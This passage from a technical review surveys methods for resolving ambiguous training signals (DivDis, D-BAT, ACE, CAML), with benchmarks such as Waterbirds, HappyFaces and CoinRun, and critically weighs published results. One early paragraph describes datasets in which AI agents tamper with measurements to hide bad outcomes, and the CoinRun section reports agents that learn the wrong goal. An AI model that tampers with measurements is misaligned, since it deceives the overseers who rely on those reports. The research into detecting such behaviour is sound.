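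Heat maps are useful here because the digit and the vehicle occupy different halves of the image. They would be harder to interpret if both rules used the same pixels, as with the colour and shape of a single object. A map for a head that has learned brightness might well cover the whole image, including the tank.

Background knowledge can sometimes identify the right head too. Daniels and colleagues tested DivDis and their own method, ACE, on two language-model datasets in which a model predicts measurements of how an AI agent's actions turned out. In the trusted source data the measurements are always right, so the rules "the outcome was good" and "every measurement reports a good outcome" fit equally well. In the target data, agents may have tampered with the measurements to hide bad outcomes, but they never tamper when the outcome is good. The intended answer is therefore "bad" whenever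 the two rules disagree, so the right head can be chosen without labelling any of these cases. DivDis distinguished real from faked successes better than the baseline methods on both datasets, and ACE did better still. A specialised method that uses the separate measurements, which DivDis and ACE ignore, did best.

### Birds, faces and tumours

The main test of DivDis uses Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Lee and colleagues removed those 240, so that the background always matched the type of bird. For unlabelled target data they used the original validation images, which include all four combinations of bird and background. A network that had learned only the background would misclassify every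 waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

They made similar changes to CelebA, which contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each annotated with 40 attributes. For each of four tasks, they chose one attribute as the label and another as the shortcut. They also used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, and made words such as "never" and "nothing" a shortcut for recognising contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy on these datasets, where the label and the shortcut are completely correlated. Group DRO is an existing method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

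| Dataset: intended feature (shortcut) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractive (smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy makeup (big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI: contradiction (negation words) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

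DivDis did best on five of the six datasets, often by a wide margin, but on the sixth, wavy hair, it did worse than ordinary training. Without the term for label proportions, its accuracy fell by about four to six points on four of the datasets and changed by less than one point on the other two.

Group DRO is a weak baseline here because it works by giving extra weight to the exceptions, and these datasets contain none. A more informative comparison is with an ensemble of two separately trained networks. On the completely correlated Waterbirds, the ensemble reached 34.8%. Using labels to choose its better member raised this only to 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. The labels helped little because neither member had learned to recognise birds well. The ensemble's 34.8% is oddly far above the 7.0% for a single network, but DivDis is well ahead of both. The method of Teney and colleagues,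 which compares gradients instead of answers, reached 33.4% in Lee and colleagues' implementation.

DivDis also needs few labels. On the completely correlated Waterbirds and CelebA data, it did better with four target labels than two other methods did with 128. One added labelled exceptions to the training set, and the other retrained the final layer of an ordinary network on a balanced set of labelled examples. Choosing between two trained heads requires only one bit of information, whereas a network that relies on the background needs many examples to learn about birds. But DivDis also used a whole set of unlabelled target images, which the other two methods did not. It is therefore most useful for saving labels when unlabelled images are cheap to collect and include enough exceptions.

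On the original datasets, which keep their exceptions, the advantage is less clear. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with JTT (Just Train Twice), which trains a network, finds the examples it misclassified, and gives them more weight in a second round. When they chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy, DivDis reached 85.6% on Waterbirds and JTT reached 86.7%. On CelebA, where hair colour was the intended feature and gender was the shortcut, DivDis reached 55.0% and JTT reached 81.1%. Two other methods also beat DivDis on CelebA.

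Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy requires someone to identify the shortcut and annotate it. When the settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, while DivDis reached 81.0% and 55.0%. DivDis is therefore the better choice when nobody has identified the shortcut, but 55.0% is still poor for a two-class problem. One possible cause is that blond men are rare throughout CelebA, so hair colour and gender are correlated in the unlabelled photographs too. A head that predicted hair colour perfectly and a head that predicted gender perfectly would then not be independent.

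Camelyon17 is a larger and less artificial test. The task is to recognise tumour tissue in small patches of microscope images, with 455,954 labelled patches for training and 600,030 unlabelled ones. The test patches come from a hospital that supplied none of the labelled training data. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. This shows the approach works at scale, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the two heads learned different meanings of the label or whether training on the new hospital's images helped in some other way.

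A chest X-ray dataset contains a shortcut that arose naturally. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat them, so a network can learn to look for the drain and then miss untreated patients. On sick patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. The gain is small, and it required knowing about the shortcut in advance, because Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled images so that exactly half showed a drain.

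### How well the results hold up

Other researchers have found DivDis more fragile than one would expect from the Waterbirds figures. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, ran the published code with different network designs and different kinds of pretraining, the initial training on large general datasets. On the completely correlated Waterbirds, the second-best combination of design and pretraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, even though they always used the correct answers to pick the better head. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well it would work with DivDis, and the network with the third-best ImageNet accuracy failed completely on both datasets they tried.

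Adding heads made little difference. With three, four and five heads, the 49.4% became 51.7%, 49.6% and 48.4%, and results worsened as the number of heads grew towards 64. Lee and colleagues' own test on the four-image collages of Teney and colleagues had a similar result. Four heads recognised the digit almost perfectly, but the best head for the hardest of the four images scored 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 68.7% for training on that feature directly.

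Benoit and colleagues explain why diversity alone can't guarantee success. They prove that for any set of n target inputs with two labels, there are 2n − 1 rules that do no better than chance, even though every two of them disagree on at least half of the inputs. In the tank example, suppose the two target inputs are photographs of a tank on a cloudy day and an empty field on a sunny day, and the intended rule is "tank". The other three rules, "sunny", "tank or sunny" and "tank and sunny", disagree with one another on at least one input, and none gets more than one right. If the network learned only these three, a person who labelled both photographs would still have no good rule to choose. DivDis works only if the intended feature is already reasonably easy for the network to learn, which depends on the network's design and pretraining.

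Daniels and colleagues repeated the test on the original Waterbirds, with its 240 exceptions. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%, above the 51.1% for ordinary training but well below the 81.0% and 85.6% reported in the original paper. They reused settings chosen for the completely correlated version, which may account for part of the gap. Their own method, ACE, trains the heads to disagree confidently only on a limited share of the target inputs, where they already disagree most. ACE reached 70.9%, which is not a clear improvement over DivDis given the variation between runs.

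The difference was larger for the head that had learned the shortcut. ACE's background head identified the background correctly 90.7% of the time, and DivDis's only 72.9%. This fits the objection about hesitation, since a DivDis head can reduce its loss by mixing bird and background cues instead of relying on one of them. This mixing can also affect which questions a learner asks, because two mixed rules may disagree about pictures that have little to do with the choice between birds and backgrounds.

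### Training on the answers

DivDis uses a person's labels only to select a head. It is more common to add the newly labelled examples to the training set and train again, but well-chosen queries can then help no more than random ones. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labelled examples and requested 500 more in five rounds. Methods designed to find informative examples were good at finding exceptions to the shortcut. Exceptions made up 30% of the queries chosen by BADGE, which looks for examples that are both uncertain and varied, compared with 3.6% of random queries. But on Waterbirds, adding BADGE's queries to the training set gave an accuracy of only 39.1% on the exceptions in the test set, compared with 43.8% for random queries.

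Chew and Wang give two reasons. First, the new labels are a small part of the training set, so the old ones dominate the loss. At 30%, the 500 queries contain about 150 exceptions, or 3% of the final 5,000 examples. Second, a large network can memorise those few exceptions individually and still use the shortcut for everything else.

Their method, CAML, keeps the new labels separate. In its simplest form, it minimises

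L_old(θ) + L_new(θ − η∇L_old(θ)),

where L_old and L_new are the losses on the old and new examples, θ is the network's weights and η is a small step size. The second term measures how well the network would do on the new examples after one more training step on the old ones. For small η, it is approximately

L_new(θ) − η ∇L_new(θ) · ∇L_old(θ),

so it favours weights from which the same change would improve both losses. Suppose the old examples are sunny tanks and cloudy empty fields, and the new ones are cloudy tanks. If the network relies on sunshine, another step on the old examples will strengthen that reliance and make its answers on cloudy tanks worse. The two gradients then point in opposing directions, and the second term grows. In later rounds, CAML takes the trial step on the combined objective from all earlier rounds.

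With queries chosen in the same way, CAML raised accuracy on exceptions in Waterbirds from 39.1% to 69.0%. It also raised accuracy with random queries from 43.8% to 57.8%, so much of the benefit comes from how the method uses the labels. The gains grew with the share of exceptions among the queries and with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes memorising harder. Once a network has memorised the new examples, their gradient is close to zero and the extra term has little effect, which would explain why weight decay helps. CAML also needs more computation, because each training step takes one pass through the network for the original data and another for every round of questions, or six passes after five rounds.

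Chew and Wang's figures are not directly comparable with those for DivDis, because the networks, the data and the number of labels (500 against 16) all differ. But training on the labels might teach a network to recognise birds even if neither head has learned to. DivDis cannot do this, because it uses the labels only to choose between heads it has already trained.

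## Training a second model to disagree with the first

DivDis pushes its heads towards independent answers, whereas the method in *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) trains one network to contradict another. The method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), first trains a network in the ordinary way. It then trains a second network to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled data from a different distribution, called out-of-distribution (OOD) data. If the first network has learned "sunny", it answers "no" to a photograph of a tank on a cloudy day. The second network has to answer "yes" to that photograph and still fit the source labels, which it can do by recognising tanks.

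### The agreement loss

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "yes" that the two networks give an unlabelled input. If we drew one answer from each network at random, the answers would differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂. The agreement loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

A = −ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

Suppose the first network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a sunny empty field. If the second network gives it 0.1, their answers differ with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the second network also gives it 0.9, the probability that their answers differ is 0.18, and the loss is about 1.71. If the second network gives it 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, which is lower than for agreement but higher than for confident disagreement.

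The second network minimises its ordinary loss on the source labels plus the average agreement loss on the unlabelled data, multiplied by a weight α that the user sets. The first network stays fixed. With more than two classes, D-BAT counts one network's predicted class as "yes" and all the others as "no". The loss is a sum over single inputs, so it works with small batches, whereas DivDis needs many inputs at once to estimate mutual information.

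Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks together, but found this unstable. In a simple test with points in a plane, joint training produced two relatively simple boundaries, but they were more complex than those from training one network after the other. It also missed the simplest boundary. They prefer to keep the simplest rule because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious. Using two separate networks also avoids a risk of sharing features, because an output head cannot use a feature that the shared part of the network has discarded.

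The argument for D-BAT is a worst-case bound. If the intended rule fits the source labels, the first network's error on the target data can't exceed its disagreement there with the fitting rule that differs from it most. Training the second network is an attempt to find that rule. If the target data contain all four kinds of tank photograph in equal numbers, "tank" differs from "sunny" on half the photographs, and each compound rule differs from "sunny" on a quarter. A network that has learned "sunny" is therefore wrong on at most half the photographs, and on exactly half if the army meant "tank".

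This bound depends on how well the search finds the most different rule. Gradient descent cannot maximise a count of disagreements, because a count doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so every method of this kind uses a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, for two substitutes from related methods, the model that minimises the substitute may not be the one that disagrees most, even with perfect optimisation. They did not prove this for D-BAT's loss, but they note that it has no formal guarantee either. Their own substitute found more disagreement than the existing ones in almost 80% of their tests.

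### What the theorem assumes

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a different feature in a simple case. Each input has a colour C and a shape S, and C, S and the label Y are each 0 or 1. In the source data C = S = Y, with half the examples at 0 and half at 1. The first model has learned to answer with the colour. If the unlabelled data contain only combinations of colour and shape that the source data lack, the second model will answer with the shape alone (Theorem 3.1).

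The two missing combinations are C = 1 with S = 0, where the first model answers 1, and C = 0 with S = 1, where it answers 0. The agreement loss is zero only if the second model gives the opposite answer on both combinations, which means its answer equals S. The source labels already fix the answers when C and S are equal, so the second model's rule is S everywhere.

In the tank example, the unlabelled set would contain tanks on cloudy days and empty fields on sunny ones. The theorem treats a rule as a list of four answers, so it doesn't show that a network trained on real photographs would find the rule "tank". The theorem is also symmetric, so if the first model had learned the shape, the second would learn the colour, and somebody would still have to decide which rule was intended.

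As with DivDis, the second network can satisfy the loss by treating the source photographs and the unlabelled ones differently. If the unlabelled ones come from a different camera, it could learn "sunny" for the army's camera and "not sunny" for the other. That rule fits every label and contradicts the first network on every unlabelled photograph. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails this way when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning another feature.

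This makes the source of the unlabelled data important. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes the need for a separate unlabelled set as a drawback of earlier disagreement methods and proposes a method that doesn't need one. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) creates its own set by blurring each training image with a probability of 30%. The model's heads learn to label the clean images correctly and to disagree about the blurred ones. This may help a system detect poor images, but it would not separate "tank" from "sunny", because a blurred picture of a tank in sunshine still shows both.

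### From coloured digits to tumours

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three artificial datasets with complete correlation and three more natural ones. In Colored-MNIST, every digit has its own colour in training and a random colour in testing. The two "dominoes" datasets stack a 0 or a 1 on a picture of clothing or a vehicle, much like the stacked images of Shah and colleagues. For Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of household and office object, the networks trained on product pictures and clip art and were tested on ordinary photographs. The table gives test accuracy for a single model. In the last column, the unlabelled data differed from both the training data and the test data.

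| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| MNIST/Fashion dominoes | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST/CIFAR dominoes | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds (with exceptions) | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

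The Colored-MNIST result in the last column comes from an easier task with five digits, on which ordinary training reached 27.1%. For Office-Home, ordinary training in the second setting also reached 51.7%, so D-BAT gave no improvement.

The large gains on the artificial datasets show that the second network often learned a feature the first had ignored. But the figures are for the better of the two networks, which Pagliardini and colleagues picked by its accuracy on labelled validation data. For the artificial datasets, the shortcut was random in the validation data. So D-BAT, like DivDis, needs someone to supply labels that distinguish the rules.

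The drop from 73.3% to 58.0% on the MNIST/CIFAR dominoes shows how much the unlabelled images matter. For the lower figure, the unlabelled images paired digits with frogs, cats and other things, but never with a car or a truck. The second network had to contradict the digit on these images, but without cars or trucks in them, nothing tied its answer to the intended feature.

The improvement on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, is harder to interpret. The best α was one millionth, so an unlabelled patch can pull on the second network's output at most a millionth as hard as a badly misclassified labelled patch. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that small weights suit large networks and unlabelled data that resemble the training data, because a strong penalty would then force the second network to make mistakes. It is doubtful that such a weak penalty accounts for a gain of 12.8 points. Simply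 passing the new hospital's images through the network during training may have helped, because networks of this type rescale their internal signals using averages over the images they process.

### Uncertainty far from the boundary

Averaging the predictions of two networks gives an uncertain answer wherever their predictions contradict each other. Pagliardini and colleagues compared D-BAT pairs with deep ensembles on telling the digits 0 and 1 apart. They showed trained pairs of networks artificial images of the form t·(image of a 1) + (1 − t)·(image of a 0), with t running from −1 to 2. Only t = 0 and t = 1 give real digits. The deep ensembles were uncertain near the boundary between the two classes and confident elsewhere, even for t well outside the range 0 to 1. The D-BAT pairs, which had been trained to give different answers on the digits 2 to 9, were also uncertain well outside that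 range. Both kinds of ensemble classified about 99% of real test digits correctly.

A second test used ensembles of four networks trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. D-BAT used the other five classes as unlabelled data, and the test images came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Deep ensembles and dropout often gave their predicted class a probability above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT was about as accurate as the other methods on the five training classes, scoring 91.2%, compared with 92% for deep ensembles and 90.4% for dropout.

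These tests show that D-BAT is less confident about unfamiliar images, but not that it detects ambiguity. Unlike disagreement between networks trained from different seeds, D-BAT's disagreement is not evidence that the labels fit more than one plausible rule, because the training objective rewards disagreement either way. Even if the first network has learned the intended rule and no other plausible rule fits the labels, the second network will still contradict it as far as the source labels and α allow. Asking a person about such a contradiction would only rule out an artificial rule.

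### Opposite or independent?

D-BAT and DivDis need different unlabelled data, as the four-rule example shows. DivDis suits a set in which all four kinds of photograph are equally common, because "tank" and "sunny" are then independent. D-BAT suits a set that contains only the two unseen combinations, tanks on cloudy days and empty fields on sunny ones, because the two rules then give opposite answers for every photograph.

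Benoit and colleagues describe such sets by their *spurious ratio*, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut gives the intended answer. The table shows what each ratio means for "tank" and "sunny" when tanks and empty fields are equally common.

| Spurious ratio | Disagreement between "tank" and "sunny" | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the two unseen combinations) | 100% | 1.00 |
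| 0.25 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 (all four combinations equally) | 50% | 0 |
| 1 (only the two training combinations) | 0% | 1.00 |

With a ratio of 0, the conditions of D-BAT's theorem hold, and D-BAT rewards exactly the rule "tank". DivDis, however, gives the same pair of rules its highest penalty for mutual information. A head could avoid that penalty without detecting tanks by answering "yes" to half the cloudy tanks and half the sunny fields, perhaps based on how windy it was.

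With a ratio of 0.5, D-BAT is the one in difficulty. Half of its unlabelled photographs now look just like the source data, so the agreement loss pushes the second network to contradict answers that the labels say are right. Suppose the first network is certain of its answers, and let p be the second network's probability of "yes" for a sunny tank. Such photographs make up half the source data and a quarter of the unlabelled data, so they contribute −½ ln p − ¼α ln(1 − p) to the total loss. This is smallest at

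p = 1/(1 + α/2).

With α = 1, the second network gives a sunny tank only a 0.67 probability of "yes", although the source label is "yes". With α above 2, it outputs "no" for the sunny tank. It has then learned "not sunny", which contradicts "sunny" on every input. A smaller α avoids this mistake but pushes the network away from the shortcut less strongly.

Benoit and colleagues confirmed both predictions with straight-line classifiers on points in a square, where a horizontal boundary (the shortcut) and a vertical boundary both fit the labels. To make the comparison fair, they used a version of DivDis that, like D-BAT, trains its rules one after the other. With a ratio of 0, D-BAT found the vertical boundary and DivDis found a diagonal one. With a ratio of 0.5, DivDis found the vertical boundary and D-BAT reversed the shortcut, misclassifying its own training data. Pagliardini and colleagues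 had examined a case with a ratio of 0 and concluded that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use". Their example is sound, but the result with a ratio of 0.5 is equally strong evidence against their own measure.

The same pattern appeared on the MNIST/CIFAR dominoes, where moving away from a method's best ratio lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and adjusting α did not recover it. The effect was much smaller on CelebA photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6% with a ratio of 0 and 82.8% with a ratio of 0.5, while DivDis rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. Both fell to about 74% with a ratio of 1, where the unlabelled data repeat the correlation in the source data. Average accuracy can hide large errors on small groups, but these results suggest that for real photographs, the exact ratio matters less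 than having plenty of unlabelled examples that break the correlation.

Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of the ratio. If the first network has learned the shortcut, the ratio is that network's accuracy on the unlabelled data, so labelling a few dozen randomly chosen examples would give a rough estimate. Those labels would often also reveal that the shortcut fails, so the estimate is mainly useful for finding a better rule once someone knows the first is wrong.

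### Which network, and how many

Benoit and colleagues proved that a set of diverse rules can all do no better than chance. They also tested what happens in practice, using a two-class task built from CIFAR-10 with a shortcut that networks learn easily. To gauge how naturally networks learn a rule, they trained two networks on its labels and measured how much the two agreed on new images. Random labels scored 0.63 and the intended rule 0.83. The rules that D-BAT and DivDis found scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they were about as natural for the network as the intended rule. But they gave the intended answer for only 60.1% and 57.3% of test images, which means they were mostly unrelated to what the labels meant.

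Pretraining makes the intended rule easier to find. On the completely correlated Waterbirds, a network that started from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 8.6% with ordinary training, 15.0% with D-BAT and 25.0% with DivDis. The same design, pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, reached 30.1%, 67.7% and 70.5% respectively. On Office-Home, replacing this network with a vision transformer raised accuracy with ordinary training from 58.3% to 75.9%. D-BAT added 3.3 points to the transformer's accuracy and nothing to the original network's. DivDis did worse than ordinary training with both.

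The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In another CIFAR-10 test, Benoit and colleagues used two shortcuts that both matched every training label. A simple multilayer network tends to learn one, and ResNet18, an image network, tends to learn the other. When the unlabelled images reversed the simple network's shortcut and left the other uncorrelated with the label, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with ResNet18. When they reversed ResNet18's shortcut instead, the results were 55.4% and 77.0%. To choose good unlabelled data for D-BAT, a user therefore needs some idea of which shortcut the network will learn, which is often what the user is trying to find out.

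Training more than two networks did not help D-BAT when it used a vision transformer on the completely correlated Waterbirds. The second network had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1%, while the third, fourth and fifth scored 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%. The loss may be partly responsible when there are only two labels. If the first two networks confidently give opposite answers to a photograph, a third cannot contradict both. Its two agreement losses add up to −ln p − ln(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to one of the labels. This sum is smallest at p = 0.5, so training pushes the network towards a probability of 0.5 instead of a new rule. In Pagliardini and colleagues' tests, larger D-BAT ensembles did outperform deep ensembles of the same size on the original Waterbirds and Office-Home, but the deep ensembles were not trained to be diverse.

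### When unlimited data cannot identify the rule

Another approach uses labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, examine when this is possible. In their model, an intended feature x determines the label y apart from some noise. A spurious feature v depends on the label in turn:

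v = μy + noise,

where μ can differ between environments. All the quantities follow bell curves, and the relation between x and y is the same everywhere.

If μ is also the same everywhere, all the environments have the same distribution. The relation between v and y is then as stable as that between x and y, so stability cannot show which feature is spurious. Zhou and colleagues prove that this test cannot identify the intended features, however many examples the learner has. An example is the earlier case in which every camera photographs tanks only in sunshine.

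When μ does vary, the number of examples needed falls with the square of the variation, so environments that differ half as much require four times as many examples. The variation must also cover every spurious feature. Zhou and colleagues' general condition requires at least one more environment than there are spurious features (21 environments for 20 features), though fewer can be enough when the features vary in a structured way. They also show that, under an unproven assumption about computational difficulty, some problems have no efficient algorithm even though the data are enough to determine the answer.

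In the simulations, an algorithm had to pick out the four intended features from a list of twenty. It found 20% of them when the environments differed only slightly, no better than guessing, and all of them when the environments differed more. The results on real images are less clear. On Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting raised worst-group accuracy from 74% to 86% for a method that looks for stable features, but also from 68% to 84% for ordinary training. That setting also removed the shared bias from the training data, which would make the task easier for any method.

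The theorem does not apply directly to D-BAT, which uses unlabelled data and produces several rules without choosing between them. Unlabelled photographs can show where the "tank" and "sunny" rules disagree, but not which rule the army meant.

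## Finding the second goal in HappyFaces and CoinRun

In the tank story, the army clearly meant tanks. HappyFaces, a benchmark from the Oxford company Aligned AI, pairs two features that a user could equally well have meant. Every labelled image shows either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" written on it or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD". A program trained on these images could learn to detect emotions or to read text. If it later receives a smiling face marked "SAD", the right label depends on what its users wanted it for.

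### Smiles and captions

A program receives the labelled images and a set of unlabelled ones that mix all four combinations of face and word. It has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text. A person then only needs to say once which was meant. The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict, which equals one minus the spurious ratio described earlier. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the program has few conflicting images to learn from.

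Aligned AI tests both classifiers on images in which the four combinations are equally common, and averages their accuracy. Two copies of the text reader would score 100% on text and 50% on expressions, so a program can reach 75% without finding a second rule. The benchmark's two measures are the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers pass 90%, and the average score over mix rates from 0 to 30%. Aligned AI's first comparison included DivDis and two versions of its own method, which was then unpublished. The best results were a score of 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of 90.3% over the whole range. That average is about three fifths of the way from the 75% baseline to a perfect score.

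One forum commenter thought the benchmark was closer to a clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and use the labelled images to identify two of them. That would leave the smiling faces marked "SAD" and the unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". Calling the first group happy and the second sad gives the expression rule, and the reverse gives the text rule. The program could also give both groups the same label, so four rules fit, as with the tanks. HappyFaces scores only the expression and text rules. Neither would be right for a user who wanted images with any sign of happiness, which would mean "smiling or marked HAPPY".

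In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, the Aligned AI cofounder discussed how many rules a learner should consider. Suppose each training image shows a zero above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could use hundreds, since each curve of each zero is enough to classify the image. Armstrong says the unlabelled data determine which rules matter. If they contain a zero above a one, the program should separate top from bottom, and if they contain digits with mismatched left and right halves, it should separate left from right. The program can then ignore most of the possible rules, but it will also miss any distinction that the unlabelled data don't contain.

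### A coin that was always on the right

The same ambiguity can affect the goal that an agent learns from rewards. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing whether agents trained on some levels can play others. The character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles between them. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The obstacles change from level to level but the coin is always at the end, so an agent earns the same rewards whether its goal is "get the coin" or "go right".

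Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agents kept their abilities but pursued the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere. Both remedies reward the agent in levels where the two goals differ, which amounts to labelling the exceptions in advance.

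In CoinRun, "reach the end wall" fit the training rewards as well as "go right" and "get the coin" did. The agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. In a test with 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. An actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall, but this one went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned "reach the wall" and the actor "go right". A learner that formed only two candidate goals could therefore form these two and leave out "get the coin".

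### Two reward functions from fifty levels

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to the game. As far as they describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, which provides examples of situations with and without a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right. It saves the images from the first 50 time steps of each level and receives no reward.
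3. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training, and produces two reward functions that fit the old rewards. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. The agent either maximises the average of the two functions, which Armstrong and colleagues call the "prudent" policy, or shows a person a high-scoring image for each function and asks which is correct.
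5. If the person chooses, the agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, with the chosen function supplying the rewards.

The table shows how often each agent got the coin when its position was random.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human answer | 71.70% |

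Since an agent that only moves right gets the coin more than half the time, the standard agent's 59.13% is little evidence that it was looking for coins. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE's result as a more than fourfold improvement because ACE beats the random agent by 16.2 points, while the standard agent beats it by only 3.6. ACE beat the standard agent by 12.6 points, but still missed the coin in 28% of levels. There is no result for an agent trained with true rewards on these levels, so we can't tell how many of those failures came from a poor reward function and how many from monsters and lava.

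The difference between the agents is too large to be explained by which levels they happened to play. The standard agent and the final ACE agent each played 50,000 levels, which puts the margin of error at about 0.4 points. But Armstrong and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and results can vary much more than that from one run to another. The ACE agent also practised on the new kind of level for 100,000 steps, while the standard agent did not practise on it at all. That is a small amount compared with the standard agent's 200 million steps of training, but an agent that practised with the "go right" function would have made a better comparison. The agents' behaviour is more convincing. In one level the standard agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, and in the same situation the ACE agent goes back for the coin.

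The prudent policy doesn't need a human's answer, but it works well only if the agent can achieve both goals. Under CoinRun's original rules, touching the coin ends the level, so an agent would have to reach the right-hand end first and then come back for the coin. If Armstrong and colleagues kept that rule, the prudent agent could earn more by avoiding coins on its way, which might explain some of the six-point gap between the two ACE agents. A classifier often can't compromise like this, because it has to label a cloudy tank either "yes" or "no".

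Aligned AI claimed considerably more than this experiment shows. It announced that it was the first to surpass CoinRun, by teaching an AI to "think" in human-like concepts. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported that the company saw uses in robotics and content moderation, though the paper covers only one game. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with even half of the 50 examples, but the paper gives no results for fewer than 50.

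The published procedure also lacks a step that Kahn describes, in which ACE tests which of its two hypotheses better accounts for the new data and repeats this until one fits. It is hard to see how ACE could do this, because the new levels supplied no rewards, so they gave no evidence for one reward function over the other. In the experiment, a person chose between the two, and a footnote leaves automatic selection to later papers. The paper calls ACE "proprietary" and doesn't give the loss function that produced the two candidates, so other researchers could not have reproduced the result from it.

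### Disagreeing on only some inputs

In 2025, Daniels and colleagues published an ACE loss function for image and text classifiers with two possible labels. Aligned AI partly funded the work, and both of its founders are co-authors. The researchers use the name ACE for a class of algorithms and did not test this version on CoinRun, so the game-playing agent may have used a different loss.

D-BAT and DivDis each suit a particular mixture of unlabelled data, and a user who has just collected some may not know its mixture. ACE requires only a lower bound on the mix rate. With two heads, each training step works as follows:

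1. Train both heads on the labelled examples.
2. For each unlabelled input, multiply the heads' probabilities to find how likely it is that the first answers "yes" and the second "no". Do the same for the opposite pair of answers.
3. For each pair of answers, select the inputs for which it is most likely. The lower bound, split between the two pairs, determines how many.
4. Train the heads to give those answers to the selected inputs, and ignore the other unlabelled inputs.

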